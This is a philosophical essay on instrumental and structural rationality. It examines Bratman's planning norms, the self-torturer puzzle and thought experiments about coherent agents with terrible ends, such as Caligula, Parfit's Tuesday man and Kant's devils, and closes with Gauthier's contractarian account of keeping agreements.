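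Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that, outside toy problems, there is usually no best plan for partial plans to fall short of. Suppose an office robot has to copy a document and deliver it to either of two offices. Delivering it to office 1 seems better because it takes less effort. But delivering it to office 2 and then recharging the battery is worth more than just delivering it to office 1, and delivering it to office 1 and then recharging is worth more still. Adding another useful errand to the lower-ranked plan can reverse the ranking again. The robot will also keep learning new things, and it can't redo all its planning each time. Pollock concludes that such an agent has to make many small plans of limited scope, which is close to what Bratman says people do.

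### Consistency, coherence and stability

Plans can do this work only if the planner generally keeps to certain norms. Bratman's main ones are consistency, means-end coherence and stability.

Consistency requires that a person's plans be possible to carry out together, given what she believes. A man who intends to spend all of Saturday in Leeds and all of the same Saturday in Bristol violates this norm.

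Means-end coherence requires a planner to decide in time on the means he thinks necessary. Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, describes a swimmer who intends to race tomorrow and believes that he will race only if he intends to register online. Registration is about to close, he has had plenty of time to think about it, and he still doesn't intend to register. A man going to Boston can coherently leave his route from the airport open, because he can reasonably expect to choose one later.

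The norm of stability requires a planner to resist reopening a decision when she has learned nothing new. A woman violates this norm if she books a flight to Boston on Monday, cancels it on Tuesday and books it again on Wednesday without learning anything new about the trip. Her intentions are consistent each day, and she takes the means to whatever she intends that day, so her mistake appears only when one considers the three days together.

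All this gives the coherence claim a good deal of support. As Bratman says, plans can reliably guide and coordinate what people do only if people generally conform to the norms, so competent planners' intentions are mostly coherent.

Planners need not be coherent in everything. If the mill owner concluded that he ought to stop dumping and carried on anyway, he would break none of the three norms. Drawing up plans is also easier than following them, and some patients with frontal brain injuries can make plans on paper but fail to follow them in daily life. So an agent who makes plans and carries them out must have much of structural rationality, but need not have all of it.

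The norms also don't specify whose interests a plan should serve. The mill owner meets all three norms because his plans for the floods are consistent and stable, and he has arranged the means to carry them out.

### The ruler and his rival

Means-end coherence becomes harder to interpret when the end is a bad one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. There are two ways to read what the norm requires of him:

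- Narrow scope: if he intends to stay in power and believes that this takes an intention to kill his rival, then he ought to intend to kill his rival.
- Wide scope: he ought to make it the case that, if he intends to stay in power and believes that this takes an intention to kill his rival, he intends to kill his rival.

On the narrow reading, "ought" applies only to intending the killing. The ruler has the intention and the belief, so he ought to intend the murder, and he has brought this about just by deciding to keep his throne. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. On the wide reading, "ought" applies to the whole conditional, so the ruler can comply by giving up the intention to stay in power, giving up the belief that he must intend the killing to do so, or intending the killing. On this reading, Jo did not acquire a reason to use the cleaver, and Brunero states the norm in the same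 way.

The wide reading runs into trouble if the ruler can give up neither his ambition nor his belief about what it takes. He can then comply only by intending to kill his rival. It seems plausible that if someone ought to do a thing, he also ought to do whatever is necessary for doing it. If so, the ruler ought to intend the killing, which is the result the wide reading was supposed to avoid. Kieran Setiya made this argument in 2007, drawing on earlier work by Patricia Greenspan.

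Some philosophers reply by rejecting the principle that "ought" passes from ends to necessary means. Bratman replies that people have reason to be coherent only because they have reason to govern themselves. A man who can't revise an end isn't governing himself in pursuing it, so he has no reason to be coherent about it that could give him a reason to kill. But a ruler might not know that his ambition is fixed. He could reflect carefully on it, decide to keep it, and choose the means, which looks much like self-government. Bratman would then have to say that the ruler has a reason to intend the murder after all.

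Bratman also concedes that the ruler with the fixed ambition is still irrational if he does not intend what he thinks necessary, even though he has no reason to correct this. The best way out of the difficulty is probably to generalize that concession. If the ruler can't stop wanting the throne but also can't bring himself to order a murder, he is incoherent, and that is a good thing. We can call him structurally irrational without adding that he ought to become coherent by whatever route remains open.

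Critics also complain that the wide reading treats the three ways of complying as equally good. A squeamish ruler could persuade himself, against all the evidence, that his rival is harmless. That seems less rational than giving up the throne, although it removes the incoherence just as well. The complaint would be fair if the coherence norm had to explain everything wrong with the ruler's response, but we can criticise believing against the evidence as a failure of substantive rationality. Similarly, coherence permits both abdication and murder, so anyone who thinks the ruler should abdicate has to appeal to the value of the rival's life.

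### Whether coherence matters

Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny have doubted that coherence in itself gives anyone a reason to do anything. On Raz's view, as Millgram explains it, reasons come from what is valuable, and adopting something as an end adds none. If visiting one's sister is worthwhile, that is a reason to buy the ticket, but if staying in power is not worthwhile, a ruler has no reason to take the means to it and loses nothing of value by dithering. *Rational Planning Agency* (Bratman 2017) addresses this challenge, including Kolodny's suggestion that caring about coherence for its own sake amounts to caring about "psychic tidiness".

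One could answer the sceptics by treating incoherent plans as inconsistent beliefs. Gilbert Harman observed that people who intend to do something normally believe they will do it, which is why a plan to fund one's retirement by winning the lottery sounds like a joke. The swimmer who intends to race would then believe that he will race, that he won't race unless he registers, and that he won't register. These beliefs can't all be true. Bratman objects that people are sometimes wrong about what they intend. If the swimmer doesn't realise that he still intends to race, his beliefs may be consistent even though his plans are incoherent. This seems right, so the fault lies at least partly in the plans themselves.

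Bratman's defence has changed. He first stressed that creatures with limited minds do better if they make plans and stick to them. But a policy can be useful in general and still give bad results in a particular case. Philosophers used to raise the same objection against utilitarians who said that people should never lie because a policy of honesty has the best results. If results are what matter, and a lie would do more good on this occasion, telling the truth seems mere rule-worship. Likewise, if the man going to Boston would make a better choice by reconsidering now, refusing to do so may be mere plan-worship.

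He therefore added an argument from self-government. People care about running their own lives, at a given moment and over time, and coherent planning is part of doing so. So a planner has a reason to be coherent in each case as well as in general.

Millgram doubts that people care about self-government as much as Bratman supposes. They have children, take jobs under capricious employers, and use their phones to rearrange lunch by the minute. He also points to a battalion commander who lives by others' orders. If the commander doesn't take the steps needed to carry out an order, he goes wrong in the same way as a private citizen who bungles his own project. The explanation should presumably be the same for both, but the commander has handed the running of his life to someone else. Millgram prefers to read Bratman as saying that a person who is incoherent about a practical question hasn't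 yet taken a stand on it. On this reading, making up one's mind requires coherence, whether or not one values self-government.

Millgram's version is more convincing because it covers the commander. But although the mill owner has made up his mind about the river and runs his own life, no version of the defence helps to justify his choice of ends. He deserves no credit for his coherence if the sceptics are right, and if Bratman is right, he deserves some but would deserve as much for planning coherently to treat the waste.

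### The self-torturer

The agents who have run into trouble so far have been incoherent. The philosopher Warren Quinn devised a case in which someone ruins herself through a series of choices that each seem sensible. Tenenbaum (2023) describes a version in *Precis of rational powers in action*. A scientist permanently attaches a device that gives electric shocks to a woman's body. She can turn the dial up but never down. She can barely tell one setting from the next, if at all, but the highest settings are agony. She receives $100,000 each time she moves up one setting.

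Suppose the dial has 1,000 settings above zero. At setting 0 she has no pain and no money. Setting 1 would give her $100,000 and a shock she can hardly feel, so she turns the dial. At setting 500 she has $50 million and is in some pain, but setting 501 will feel the same and she will be $100,000 richer, so she turns it again. At setting 1,000 she has $100 million and is in such pain that she would gladly give all of it back to have the device removed, but nobody can remove it.

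She prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to setting 1,000, yet she prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. Her preferences are circular, like those of the owner who kept paying to change her mind. A decision theorist will say that she must revise them, and that there is a last setting she may reach without going too far. If that setting is 400, she makes a mistake by taking the money for setting 401.

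Tenenbaum finds this very implausible. He imagines a person whose bad back already causes her as much pain as setting 400. A company offers her $100,000 to test a cosmetic that will raise her pain to setting 401. She can't feel the difference, and she would like the money for a new kitchen. Surely she may accept. But if that step is acceptable for her, it is hard to see why the same step would be unacceptable on the dial.

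A decision theorist could reply that the steps can't all be harmless, because 1,000 of them add up to agony. Perhaps one of them does more harm than $100,000 can make up for, even if nobody can feel which. Either way, comparing only the present setting with the next one is a bad policy. The woman has to consider the whole series, which means she has to plan.

### Tenenbaum's long-term ends

A planner with stable intentions can try to solve this by deciding at the start to stop at setting 200, collect $20 million, and refuse to reconsider. But when she gets there, one more step will look as attractive as ever, and the objection about plan-worship applies again.

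Tenenbaum thinks the trouble comes from assessing rationality one moment at a time. Most of what people pursue takes time and has no exact standard of success. Someone baking a cake, for example, may stop to listen to the radio between whipping the eggs and measuring the flour. One more second of radio never ruins the cake, so at every moment he may prefer to keep listening, but if he always acts on that preference, he will never finish the cake.

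In Tenenbaum's theory, such a person is permitted to turn off the radio at any moment, although he would prefer to listen. He is also required to turn it off before it is too late, but not at any particular second. So someone can be rational at every moment of an afternoon and still be irrational over the afternoon as a whole.

The woman with the device has a similar long-term end, a life relatively free of pain, which doesn't specify how much pain is too much. She may stop at any of a wide range of settings, but she must stop at one of them. The person with the bad back may take the $100,000 because one small increase in pain, with no others to follow, does not threaten that end.

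Tenenbaum thinks his theory makes Bratman's special norms for intentions unnecessary. An ideally rational novelist would write enough over the years to finish her book. Ordinary novelists may need a rule, such as 2,000 words a week, because their judgement is imperfect and they can't trust themselves to write enough without one. A novelist who managed without the rule would be no less rational.

Paul (2023), in *Rational powers and inaction*, objects to the end this solution relies on. Nobody knows a sure way to avoid chronic pain, and Tenenbaum holds that people who don't know how to achieve something can't strictly pursue it, only the different end of trying to achieve it. So the woman's end must be trying to live without much pain, and Paul finds it unclear what trying demands. It could mean making the slightest effort or doing one's best, but rational people don't aim at having done their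 best. Someone who hopes to finish a marathon tomorrow will skip an all-night party because it would stop her from finishing, even if she could go and still count as having tried.

Paul is right that people take their standards from what they are trying to achieve, but this seems to be only a limited problem for the solution. The woman may not know how to avoid every kind of pain, but she knows exactly how to avoid agony from this device. If her end is to keep its shocks bearable, Tenenbaum can make his point about her without mentioning trying.

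Brunero raises a related difficulty with two cases about Patty, a department chair who wants her dean's permission to hire a logician. In the first, she knows that blackmailing the dean would work, but she refuses on principle and lobbies a committee instead, which may not work. Tenenbaum says that an agent is irrational if she knowingly fails to pursue any sufficient means to her end, which seems to make Patty irrational for having scruples. He can avoid this result by saying that her end is now only to try to get the hire. In the second case, Patty need only collect some paperwork from Mathematics Hall, but she has a phobia of the building, so she lobbies the committee instead. Tenenbaum's reply would excuse her in this case too, although here she does seem irrational.

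Brunero suggests that the difference is that the principled Patty has good reasons for refusing and the phobic Patty does not. That would be awkward for the view that practical rationality is only about means, because one couldn't tell who was choosing means badly without first asking which reasons were good. A Humean might answer that the principled Patty wants to be honest, while the phobic Patty has a fear that she would be happy to lose. This answer distinguishes Brunero's two cases, but it would also excuse a Patty who was proud of her phobia.

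Coherence may not be enough for full rationality, even by instrumental standards. Tenenbaum describes two cowards who set out to find the Holy Grail and learn that a terrifying rabbit guards the path. Sticker keeps his goal and spends his life taking a few steps forward and running back. Shifter decides that she never wanted the Grail and goes home, as she does whenever a project turns out to be dangerous. Sticker fails to take the means to his end, but Shifter never fails in this way, because she drops the end first. Tenenbaum thinks she still falls short of ideal rationality, since her cowardice limits which ends she can pursue. Paul agrees that something is wrong with Shifter, and concludes that a fully rational agent must do more than keep her ends consistent and take the means to them. Paul thinks a norm of sticking to one's decisions might explain what is wrong with Shifter without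 judging any particular end.

The mill owner isn't a coward and he finishes what he starts, so none of this counts against him. He also differs from the woman with the device. An owner who loved the river could be in her position, destroying it one barrel at a time while telling herself that no single barrel would make any difference. That owner would have reason to set a limit, because the barrels together would deprive her of something she wanted. The mill owner doesn't want a clean river, so he doesn't have that reason.

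### Planning around people and planning with them

Much of the mill owner's planning concerns other people. He predicts when the town will petition and has the school roof ready. This is different from making plans with the town, as Bratman's "mafia case" illustrates. Two men each intend that they go to New York together, but one plans to force the other into the boot of his car at gunpoint. If he succeeds, they will both get to New York, as each intended, but they will not have made the trip together in the way that friends do, because the victim's intention to go plays no part in the kidnapper's plan.

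A trickster treats his companion a little better. In another of Bratman's examples, a man relies on his friend's intention to go to New York, but he knows that the friend means to drive and he tricks him into taking the train. Friends who really share an intention would bargain about how to travel. Bratman sets out conditions that he thinks are enough for sharing one:

- Each person intends that they make the journey.
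- Each intends that they make it partly because the other intends it too.
- Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
- Each will keep the intention, other things being equal, only if the other does.
- All this is out in the open between them.

People can coordinate very well without meeting these conditions. Bratman imagines a stranger who walks down Fifth Avenue alongside a pair of friends. He matches their pace and never bumps into them, and all three know what the others are doing. But he may be looking for a way to hold the friends up. He expects them to keep walking and adjusts to it, without intending that they get anywhere. The mill owner treats the town in much the same way.

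Once people share an intention, the ordinary norms of planning require them to show each other a good deal of consideration. If two people intend to fly somewhere together and one can't manage her luggage, the other is under rational pressure to help, because he intends that she get on the plane too. He would be incoherent if he intended that they both go but let her miss the flight over a suitcase. This follows from means-end coherence, without any added rule about kindness.

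It depends, however, on his having formed an intention that includes her. Bratman allows that there may be creatures who plan their own lives and are good at strategy but can't share intentions. The mill owner can share them, since he and his lawyer evidently work well together. But he has no shared intention with the people downstream, and the norms of planning do not require him to form one.

Acting together doesn't automatically create moral obligations either. Bratman imagines a string quartet made up of admirers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness. They can still play beautifully after each has announced that nobody owes anybody anything. People can also share an intention to torture someone. Bratman thinks that partners often do have obligations to each other, for instance because they have made promises, but that we have to defend these obligations by moral argument,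 since the norms of planning don't supply them. The mill owner and his lawyer could meet every condition on the list while they work out how to poison the wells. Unlike the fish, which have no intentions to share, the townspeople could at least become partners in some later plan.

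## Thought experiments about coherent planners with terrible or pointless ends

The norms of planning give the mill owner no reason to change course, so a critic who thinks him irrational must find fault with what he wants or doesn't want. Philosophers have tried to show that such faults exist by inventing agents who plan perfectly well for pointless or appalling ends. They give the agent as much foresight and coherence as any sensible person has, change the end, and ask whether he still seems rational. If he doesn't, rationality must require something besides planning and awareness.

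These agents usually know all the facts, because ignorance would make the result harder to interpret. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that reasons depend on the facts, while rationality depends on what a person believes. In Parfit (2001), a man who wrongly thinks his hotel is on fire may be rational to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to. But Parfit thought that when someone knows the relevant facts, it is most rational for him to do what he has most reason to do. Broome would disagree, so anyone who uses these cases against the full claim has to use "rational" as broadly as Parfit does.

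### Saucers of mud and silent radios

In her 1957 book *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe suggested telling someone "I want a saucer of mud". If asked what for, the speaker should reply that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. He isn't going to grow a seedling in it, and it doesn't remind him of home. He wants the mud as people want other things, and so will try to get some, except that he sees nothing good about having it. Listeners fail to understand him and keep guessing at a purpose he must have left out, but they don't usually conclude that he has made a mistake.

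She took this to show that a person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good", and that this good must really be "one of the many forms of good" (quoted in E. J. Bond, *On Desiring the Desirable*, 2009). He may still be wrong about the thing he wants. A man who hopes that mud will cure his arthritis is wrong about mud, but we understand him because relief from pain really is a good.

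Anscombe's man who just wants a saucer of mud could plan for it. He could look up the tides, buy a saucer and drive to an estuary at low water. He would then be a planner by Carlsmith's definition, whatever he sees in the result. But if Anscombe is right, it isn't yet clear that he has an end, and so it isn't clear that anyone can call him rational or irrational for pursuing it. Her case therefore challenges the capacity claim.

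It doesn't undermine the full claim, because very bad ends pass Anscombe's test. She discusses Satan's resolution in *Paradise Lost*, "Evil be thou my good". If someone asked Satan what was good about evil, he could answer that it keeps his will from submitting to anyone, and liberty is a form of good. The mill owner would pass even more easily, since everyone understands the attractions of money.

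In a 1993 essay, Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't do it to hear music, news or anything else. The state moves him to bring something about, which is what many theories take a desire to do, but it involves no thought that the result would be good. Quinn expected readers to agree that it gives him no reason to turn on a radio, not even a weak one. If so, an urge to do something isn't enough to give a person a reason to do it, and the simplest desire-based theories of reasons are false.

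A Humean can reply that Quinn has described a compulsion. Someone who wants a thing normally enjoys the prospect of it and minds when he doesn't get it, and the radio man may do neither. The reply is fair, but it implies that steering efficiently towards a result is not enough for having an end that could give one reasons, which again counts against the capacity claim. The full claim survives, because on the Humean's revised view a man who loved the click of the switch would have a reason to turn on radios, and a man who loved the sound of screaming would have a reason to make people scream.

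Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that some desires are irrational even though we understand them perfectly well. By "irrational" he means open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree. He does not think a desire is irrational just because it is odd. In an example he borrows from Thomas Nagel, someone wants there to be parsley on the moon, and would smuggle some into a rocket, simply because he likes the idea. Parfit considers this an excellent whim. He also thinks it is not irrational to love cold showers or hate the squeak of chalk.

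Suppose someone wants to be in great pain at some future time. He knows that he will hate the pain, that it won't relieve any guilt, and that nothing good will come of it. Parfit expects most people to find this desire irrational, because the man wants something worth avoiding.

### Agony on Tuesdays

In Parfit's best-known example, a man cares a great deal about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He cares equally about every other part of his future. If a surgeon offers him a very painful operation next Tuesday or a much milder one on Wednesday, he chooses Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as anyone would. Parfit rules out any false belief that might explain the choice. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one it will hurt, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar. He also doesn't see the pain as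 a penance or hope that it will toughen him.

Everything else about the man is normal, so only the day of the week can explain his choice, and Parfit says that this is no reason to prefer agony. Parfit is attacking the step in the Humean argument which says that a desire can be criticized only if it rests on a false belief or conflicts with other desires. This man's preferences need not conflict, because he wants to avoid pain on other days and has never wanted to avoid it on future Tuesdays.

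Parfit also gives a more familiar case, in reply to the objection that our opinions about such a preference are worthless because nobody has it. Many people care more about the near future than the distant future, and will put off a pain even if delay makes it worse. Parfit imagines a man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain starting in thirteen months over two weeks starting in eleven, because at half weight the three weeks count as only one and a half. Parfit finds it hard to believe that a pain could matter half as much for coming in 53 weeks instead of 52. He is more hesitant about the ordinary bias, in which concern declines gradually.

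Parfit applies the same test to concern for others. His "Within-a-Mile Altruist" gives generously to the victims of a fire or flood if they live less than a mile from his home, but won't help people a mile and a quarter away. Parfit calls this irrational too. A mill owner who cleaned every well within a mile of his mill, but let people drink dye from the next well, would be open to the same criticism.

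This criticism would not apply to an owner who cleaned no wells at all. In the same passage, Parfit says that having no concern for others is "deplorable" but "may not be irrational". He is criticising people who care about something but draw an arbitrary line through it, and this owner draws no line among other people's sufferings because he cares about none of them. Someone could argue that the line between oneself and everyone else is just as arbitrary, but that needs a separate argument, since most people think the difference between themselves and a stranger matters more than the difference between Tuesday and Wednesday.

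If Parfit is right about the Tuesday man, someone can plan well, know everything relevant and still be irrational, which refutes the full claim. But the example does not show that the mill owner is irrational, because Parfit's theory leaves open whether reason requires everyone to care about other people's needs.

### Caligula and the devils

In a 1999 article about Korsgaard, the American philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an "ideally coherent Caligula", a version of the Roman emperor who aims to make other people suffer. His aims never conflict, he makes no mistakes of fact, and he chooses his means well. Most people are horrified by him, and many feel sure that he has no reason at all to torture anyone.

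Philosophers disagree about what follows. John Danaher's blog post *Objectivity and Truth* (2010) describes three positions:

- Kantians think that this Caligula could not exist, because being an agent at all commits him to certain values, such as respect for human dignity.
- Humeans think that he could exist and would have a reason to torture.
- Moral realists, who believe in moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, think that he could exist but would be wrong to act on his values.

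The realist's verdict is that he acts wrongly, and it takes a further step to call him irrational.

Unlike the mill owner, Caligula gives other people's suffering enormous weight, but as a reason to cause it, as the spiteful owner did. Parfit thinks it irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, and even more irrational to want something worth avoiding. A critic could call Caligula irrational on the second ground without saying the same of the mill owner, who wants money and has no wish for anyone to suffer.

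Kant's devils are closer to the mill owner. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant claimed that even a nation of devils could establish a state if they were intelligent. These rather mild devils all need laws to protect their lives, but each is inclined to secretly exempt himself. Kant thought they could design a constitution under which their selfish aims would hold each other in check, so that in public they would behave as if they had no bad intentions. He concluded that people can form a working state without first becoming good.

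The mill owner would make a satisfactory citizen of such a state. Given the profits he expects, he will treat his waste whenever the chance of a lawsuit is greater than one in eight, so good courts could keep the wells clean even if every citizen were a devil.

The devils give the capacity claim some support. They understand laws, see why they need them, and adjust their conduct accordingly, and Kant calls them rational beings. But he thought there was more to reason than this kind of intelligence. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he remarks that a being might be supremely rational in working out how to satisfy its inclinations and never suspect that there was a moral law. He also distinguishes being rational from being responsible, which requires a capacity to be moved by that law. On his view, reason forbids the devils to make exceptions for themselves, so he would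 reject the full claim. He needed his moral theory to reach that conclusion, though, because nothing in a story where selfish planners succeed shows that their reasoning is flawed.

### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley published the standard thought experiment about the value of nature. The last man on Earth has survived the collapse of civilisation and knows that nobody will come after him. He destroys every animal and plant he can, painlessly if the reader prefers. His actions harm no people, present or future, but most readers still think he does wrong.

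Routley was attacking a principle he considered basic to Western ethics, that people may do as they please so long as they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man obeys this principle, so if he still acts wrongly, the principle leaves something out. Routley thought an environmental ethic should supply it.

None of this makes the last man irrational. A critic of the full claim would have to add that everyone has reason to spare living things and that ignoring this reason is a failure of rationality. The case also mixes indifference to nature with pointless destruction, since the last man gains nothing from it. If he burned the last forest to keep from freezing in his final winter, most people would probably judge him less harshly, although just as many trees would die. The mill owner, who kills the fish for a tenth of his profits, is more like the man who burns the forest.

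Our disapproval of the last man may not depend on harm to living things. Most people would also dislike the thought of him smashing every statue in the Louvre, though statues aren't alive. In a 1983 essay, the philosopher Thomas Hill suggested that when an act against nature troubles us, we should ask what sort of person would do it, and he thought the answer was often someone who lacks humility. This plausibly explains what is ugly about the last man, but a person can lack humility and still reason well.

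### Street's defence of the eccentrics

The philosopher Sharon Street has defended Caligula, the Tuesday man and others like them, whom she calls "ideally coherent eccentrics". On her theory, a consideration is a reason for someone if the judgement that it is a reason would survive scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. A perfectly coherent eccentric therefore has the reasons he thinks he has. Street argues that this sounds absurd only because philosophers describe the eccentrics in a sentence or two. Once we imagine one in full, she says, he is so unlike us that "irrational" no longer seems the right word.

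The philosopher Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports her two ways of filling in the Tuesday case. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, almost as if another person took over his body once a week. On Monday he is calm about the coming operation, and on Tuesday he wants to escape it. If he foresees this on Monday, he may arrange for someone to lock the ward.

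This version is close to what Parfit wrote, since Parfit's man minds the pain when it comes. But it also raises other objections, such as the Monday man's cruelty to the Tuesday man. A person who books an operation every Monday and tries to escape it every Tuesday also seems to violate Bratman's norm of stability. If that explains our reaction, the case shows only that he is structurally irrational, which a Humean can accept.

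In Street's other version, he remains indifferent throughout Tuesday. He observes the pain with detachment, as a Buddhist monk might endure hot coals. He hardly suffers in the ordinary sense, so it seems sensible for him to schedule pain for Tuesdays, when it won't bother him.

In Danaher's summary, Street says that perhaps no actual human being has values as coherent as Caligula's would have to be. She adds that if we imagined him in full and vivid detail, his reasons for valuing torture would probably seem less counterintuitive. They would still be his reasons and not ours, so we could condemn him and would be entitled to stop him. A reader commenting on exapologist's *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), a blog post sympathetic to Street, reports a further suggestion that we should set aside our intuitions about moral reasons, because what someone has moral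 reason to do may differ from what he has reason to do overall.

That suggestion is persuasive, because someone can be certain that Caligula is evil, and fight him to the death, without believing that he has made any mistake in reasoning. The people downstream could feel the same way about the mill owner. The suggestion helps Street much less with the Tuesday man, at least if his preferences stay the same all week, because he wrongs nobody and still seems irrational.

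### Whether the man on Tuesday still suffers

Chappell answers that Street's calm man feels no agony on Tuesdays, so he isn't really indifferent to it. He has the ordinary preference for undergoing pain when it won't make him suffer. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one morning that he had stopped minding the pain and infer that it was Tuesday. Philosophers normally imagine a man who disregards the pain because it falls on a Tuesday.

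To test for that, Chappell imagines someone whose psychology is the same every day and who cares about Tuesdays as such. He can choose between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences:

- On Tuesday, he will suffer intensely. The machine may make him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain.
- On Wednesday, he will suffer moderately.

If Street's calm man chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he has picked a far worse experience because of its date, and Chappell thinks this choice makes him look as irrational as Parfit said.

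A determined Humean could still deny that this choice is irrational, but Chappell has shown that the extra detail seemed to help only because it removed the agony. Indifference to agony remains as puzzling as before. Similarly, if a vivid description of Caligula makes the torture of children less shocking, we should check whether it has left out their pain.

Detail could also change our minds in another way. The reader who commented on exapologist's post wonders whether a being like Caligula would be immoral, or would be no moral agent at all, like a smarter shark or crocodile. Nobody calls a shark irrational for biting a swimmer, but that doesn't show that it reasons well. If we stop criticising Caligula because we have come to see him as a clever shark, Street hasn't shown that he is rational. We would only have stopped treating him as able to respond to reasons, even though he plans as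 well as ever, and that should worry a defender of the capacity claim.

Edward sets out a more direct argument that Parfit later gave in *On What Matters* (2011). It holds that someone who doesn't care about his own future agony still has a reason to avoid it. Subjectivism, Parfit's name for the desire-based view, implies that he has no such reason, so subjectivism is false. The argument is valid, but if the man were perfectly coherent, Street would reject the premise that he has a reason. Parfit never fully took up her kind of view. In *Responses* (Parfit 2017), he admitted that he had not tried to discuss substantive forms of Humean constructivism, partly because he knew too little about them.

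Parfit answered a related complaint from the philosopher Julia Driver, who found it arbitrary to claim that agony is bad without being able to explain why. He replied that we may be equally unable to explain why two and two couldn't make five, and that this casts no serious doubt on arithmetic. He added that Hume blamed our most "fatal errors" on our preference for nearer, lesser goods, which suggested to Parfit that Hume didn't believe his own famous remarks. A Humean could reply that these errors are fatal only in the sense that they keep us from getting other things we want.

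The comparison with arithmetic is most persuasive where almost everyone agrees. Nearly everyone who understands what agony is thinks they have reason to avoid it. People agree much less that a man has reason to protect a river he doesn't care about, so Parfit's reply gives less support to a critic of the mill owner.

### Wicked, strange or irrational

The evidence from these cases is people's reactions, mainly those of philosophers, and we can feel that something is wrong with a person for several reasons, including wickedness. Wickedness can't explain our reaction to Talia, who counts grass, or to a man who chooses to suffer on a Tuesday, because neither is wicked, but it could easily explain our reaction to Caligula. To check, we could imagine him with a harmless aim, such as keeping every door in Rome exactly half open. If he still seems irrational, cruelty isn't the whole explanation.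 But he would then seem irrational because his aim is pointless, and nobody can say that of the mill owner's profits.

Strangeness is harder to rule out. Parfit does not condemn everything unusual, since he approves of parsley on the moon. He also mentions a story about Japanese couples who leap off precipices at the height of their ecstasy, so that their lives end at the best point. He thinks this desire is not clearly irrational, because someone could reasonably want to avoid the fading of ecstasy. He also does not assume that common attitudes are reasonable, since he takes seriously the charge that our bias towards the near is irrational.

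Familiarity may still influence such verdicts. In *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski (2025) points out that common sense approves of some ways of caring about time and not others, and that it is surprisingly hard to justify the difference. For example, people prefer their suffering to be in the past. This preference depends on when a pain occurs, as does a preference about pain on Tuesdays, yet few people find it mad. Parfit objects to concerns that follow a "purely positional" property and draw an arbitrary line. Without an account of which lines are arbitrary, we may be excusing some biases because we share them.

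Anscombe's saucer of mud raises a different difficulty, because we have to understand what someone is trying to do before we can tell that it is foolish. A traveller who found a village where everyone kept mud in saucers would look for a custom or a medical use before deciding that the villagers were irrational. Anscombe rules out every such explanation, so we can't make sense of the person at all. The example is useful evidence about what it takes to have an end, but poor evidence about which ends a rational person may have.

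A philosopher can also stipulate something impossible without noticing. A novelist can write that a mathematician has discovered the largest prime number, and readers will follow the plot, although Euclid proved that there is no such number. A philosopher can just as easily write that Caligula's values are perfectly coherent. If Kantians are right that he can't value his own agency without valuing other people's, his values contain a contradiction that the story leaves out. A Humean therefore can't use the story to prove that coherence permits cruelty. To refute her, though, Kantians need to show that his values conflict rather than appeal to their horror at him.

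The mill owner is easier to imagine. Plenty of people have polluted rivers for money, and he needs to be coherent only about his mill and the river, not about everything he values. He has an ordinary end, bears no malice, and draws no arbitrary line among his victims, so if people judged him irrational, it would be hard to attribute that to strangeness or confusion. But it is not obvious that many people would judge him irrational without being asked.

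## Models of self-interested planners in a society and in nature

People may disagree about whether the mill owner is irrational, but one can calculate whether indifference harms a planner's own interests. The mill owner's indifference does him no harm because the town can do little to help or hurt him. Most people depend more on their neighbours, and some live off animals or forests that they could destroy. If indifference were always self-defeating for such people, even an instrumentalist could condemn it. David Gauthier's model of agreements between people and Colin Clark's model of a company that harvests a living species can be used to work out when it is.

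Expected utility theory is not enough by itself when an outcome depends on several people. Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, points out that nobody can calculate expected utilities in such cases without assuming something about what the others will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of these situations, supplies the assumptions. Game theorists usually assume that all the players maximise their own expected utility, and that everyone knows this, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

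### Two dyers on a lake

Suppose two dyers work on opposite shores of a lake and rinse their cloth in its water. Treating the waste costs a dyer £3,000 a year. Each workshop that doesn't treat its waste spoils cloth on both shores, which costs each dyer £2,000 a year.

| | The other dyer treats | The other dyer dumps |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of treating | £3,000 | £5,000 |
| Cost of dumping | £2,000 | £4,000 |

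Each dyer saves £1,000 by dumping, whatever the other does. So both dump and each loses £4,000, although each would have lost only £3,000 if both had treated their waste. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but would both be better off if both kept quiet than if both confessed.

The dyers could promise each other to treat their waste, but each would still save £1,000 by breaking the promise. In Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), a character called the Fool says that breaking an agreement is not against reason when it benefits the person who breaks it. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, explains that Hobbes gave a political answer, which was that people need a powerful sovereign to enforce their agreements. Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher, wanted a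 moral answer, and in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he argued that self-interested people have reason to become the kind of people who keep their word.

### When keeping one's word pays

Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for himself each time he has a choice. A constrained maximiser keeps a fair agreement with anyone he expects to keep it too, even if he could gain by cheating. But if he thinks the other dyer is about to dump waste, he will dump his own as readily as anyone.

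If people could read each other's characters perfectly, they would benefit from being constrained, because constrained people would make agreements with each other and nobody would make one with a known cheat. Gauthier assumed, more realistically, that people are "translucent", meaning that others can read them fairly well but sometimes get them wrong.

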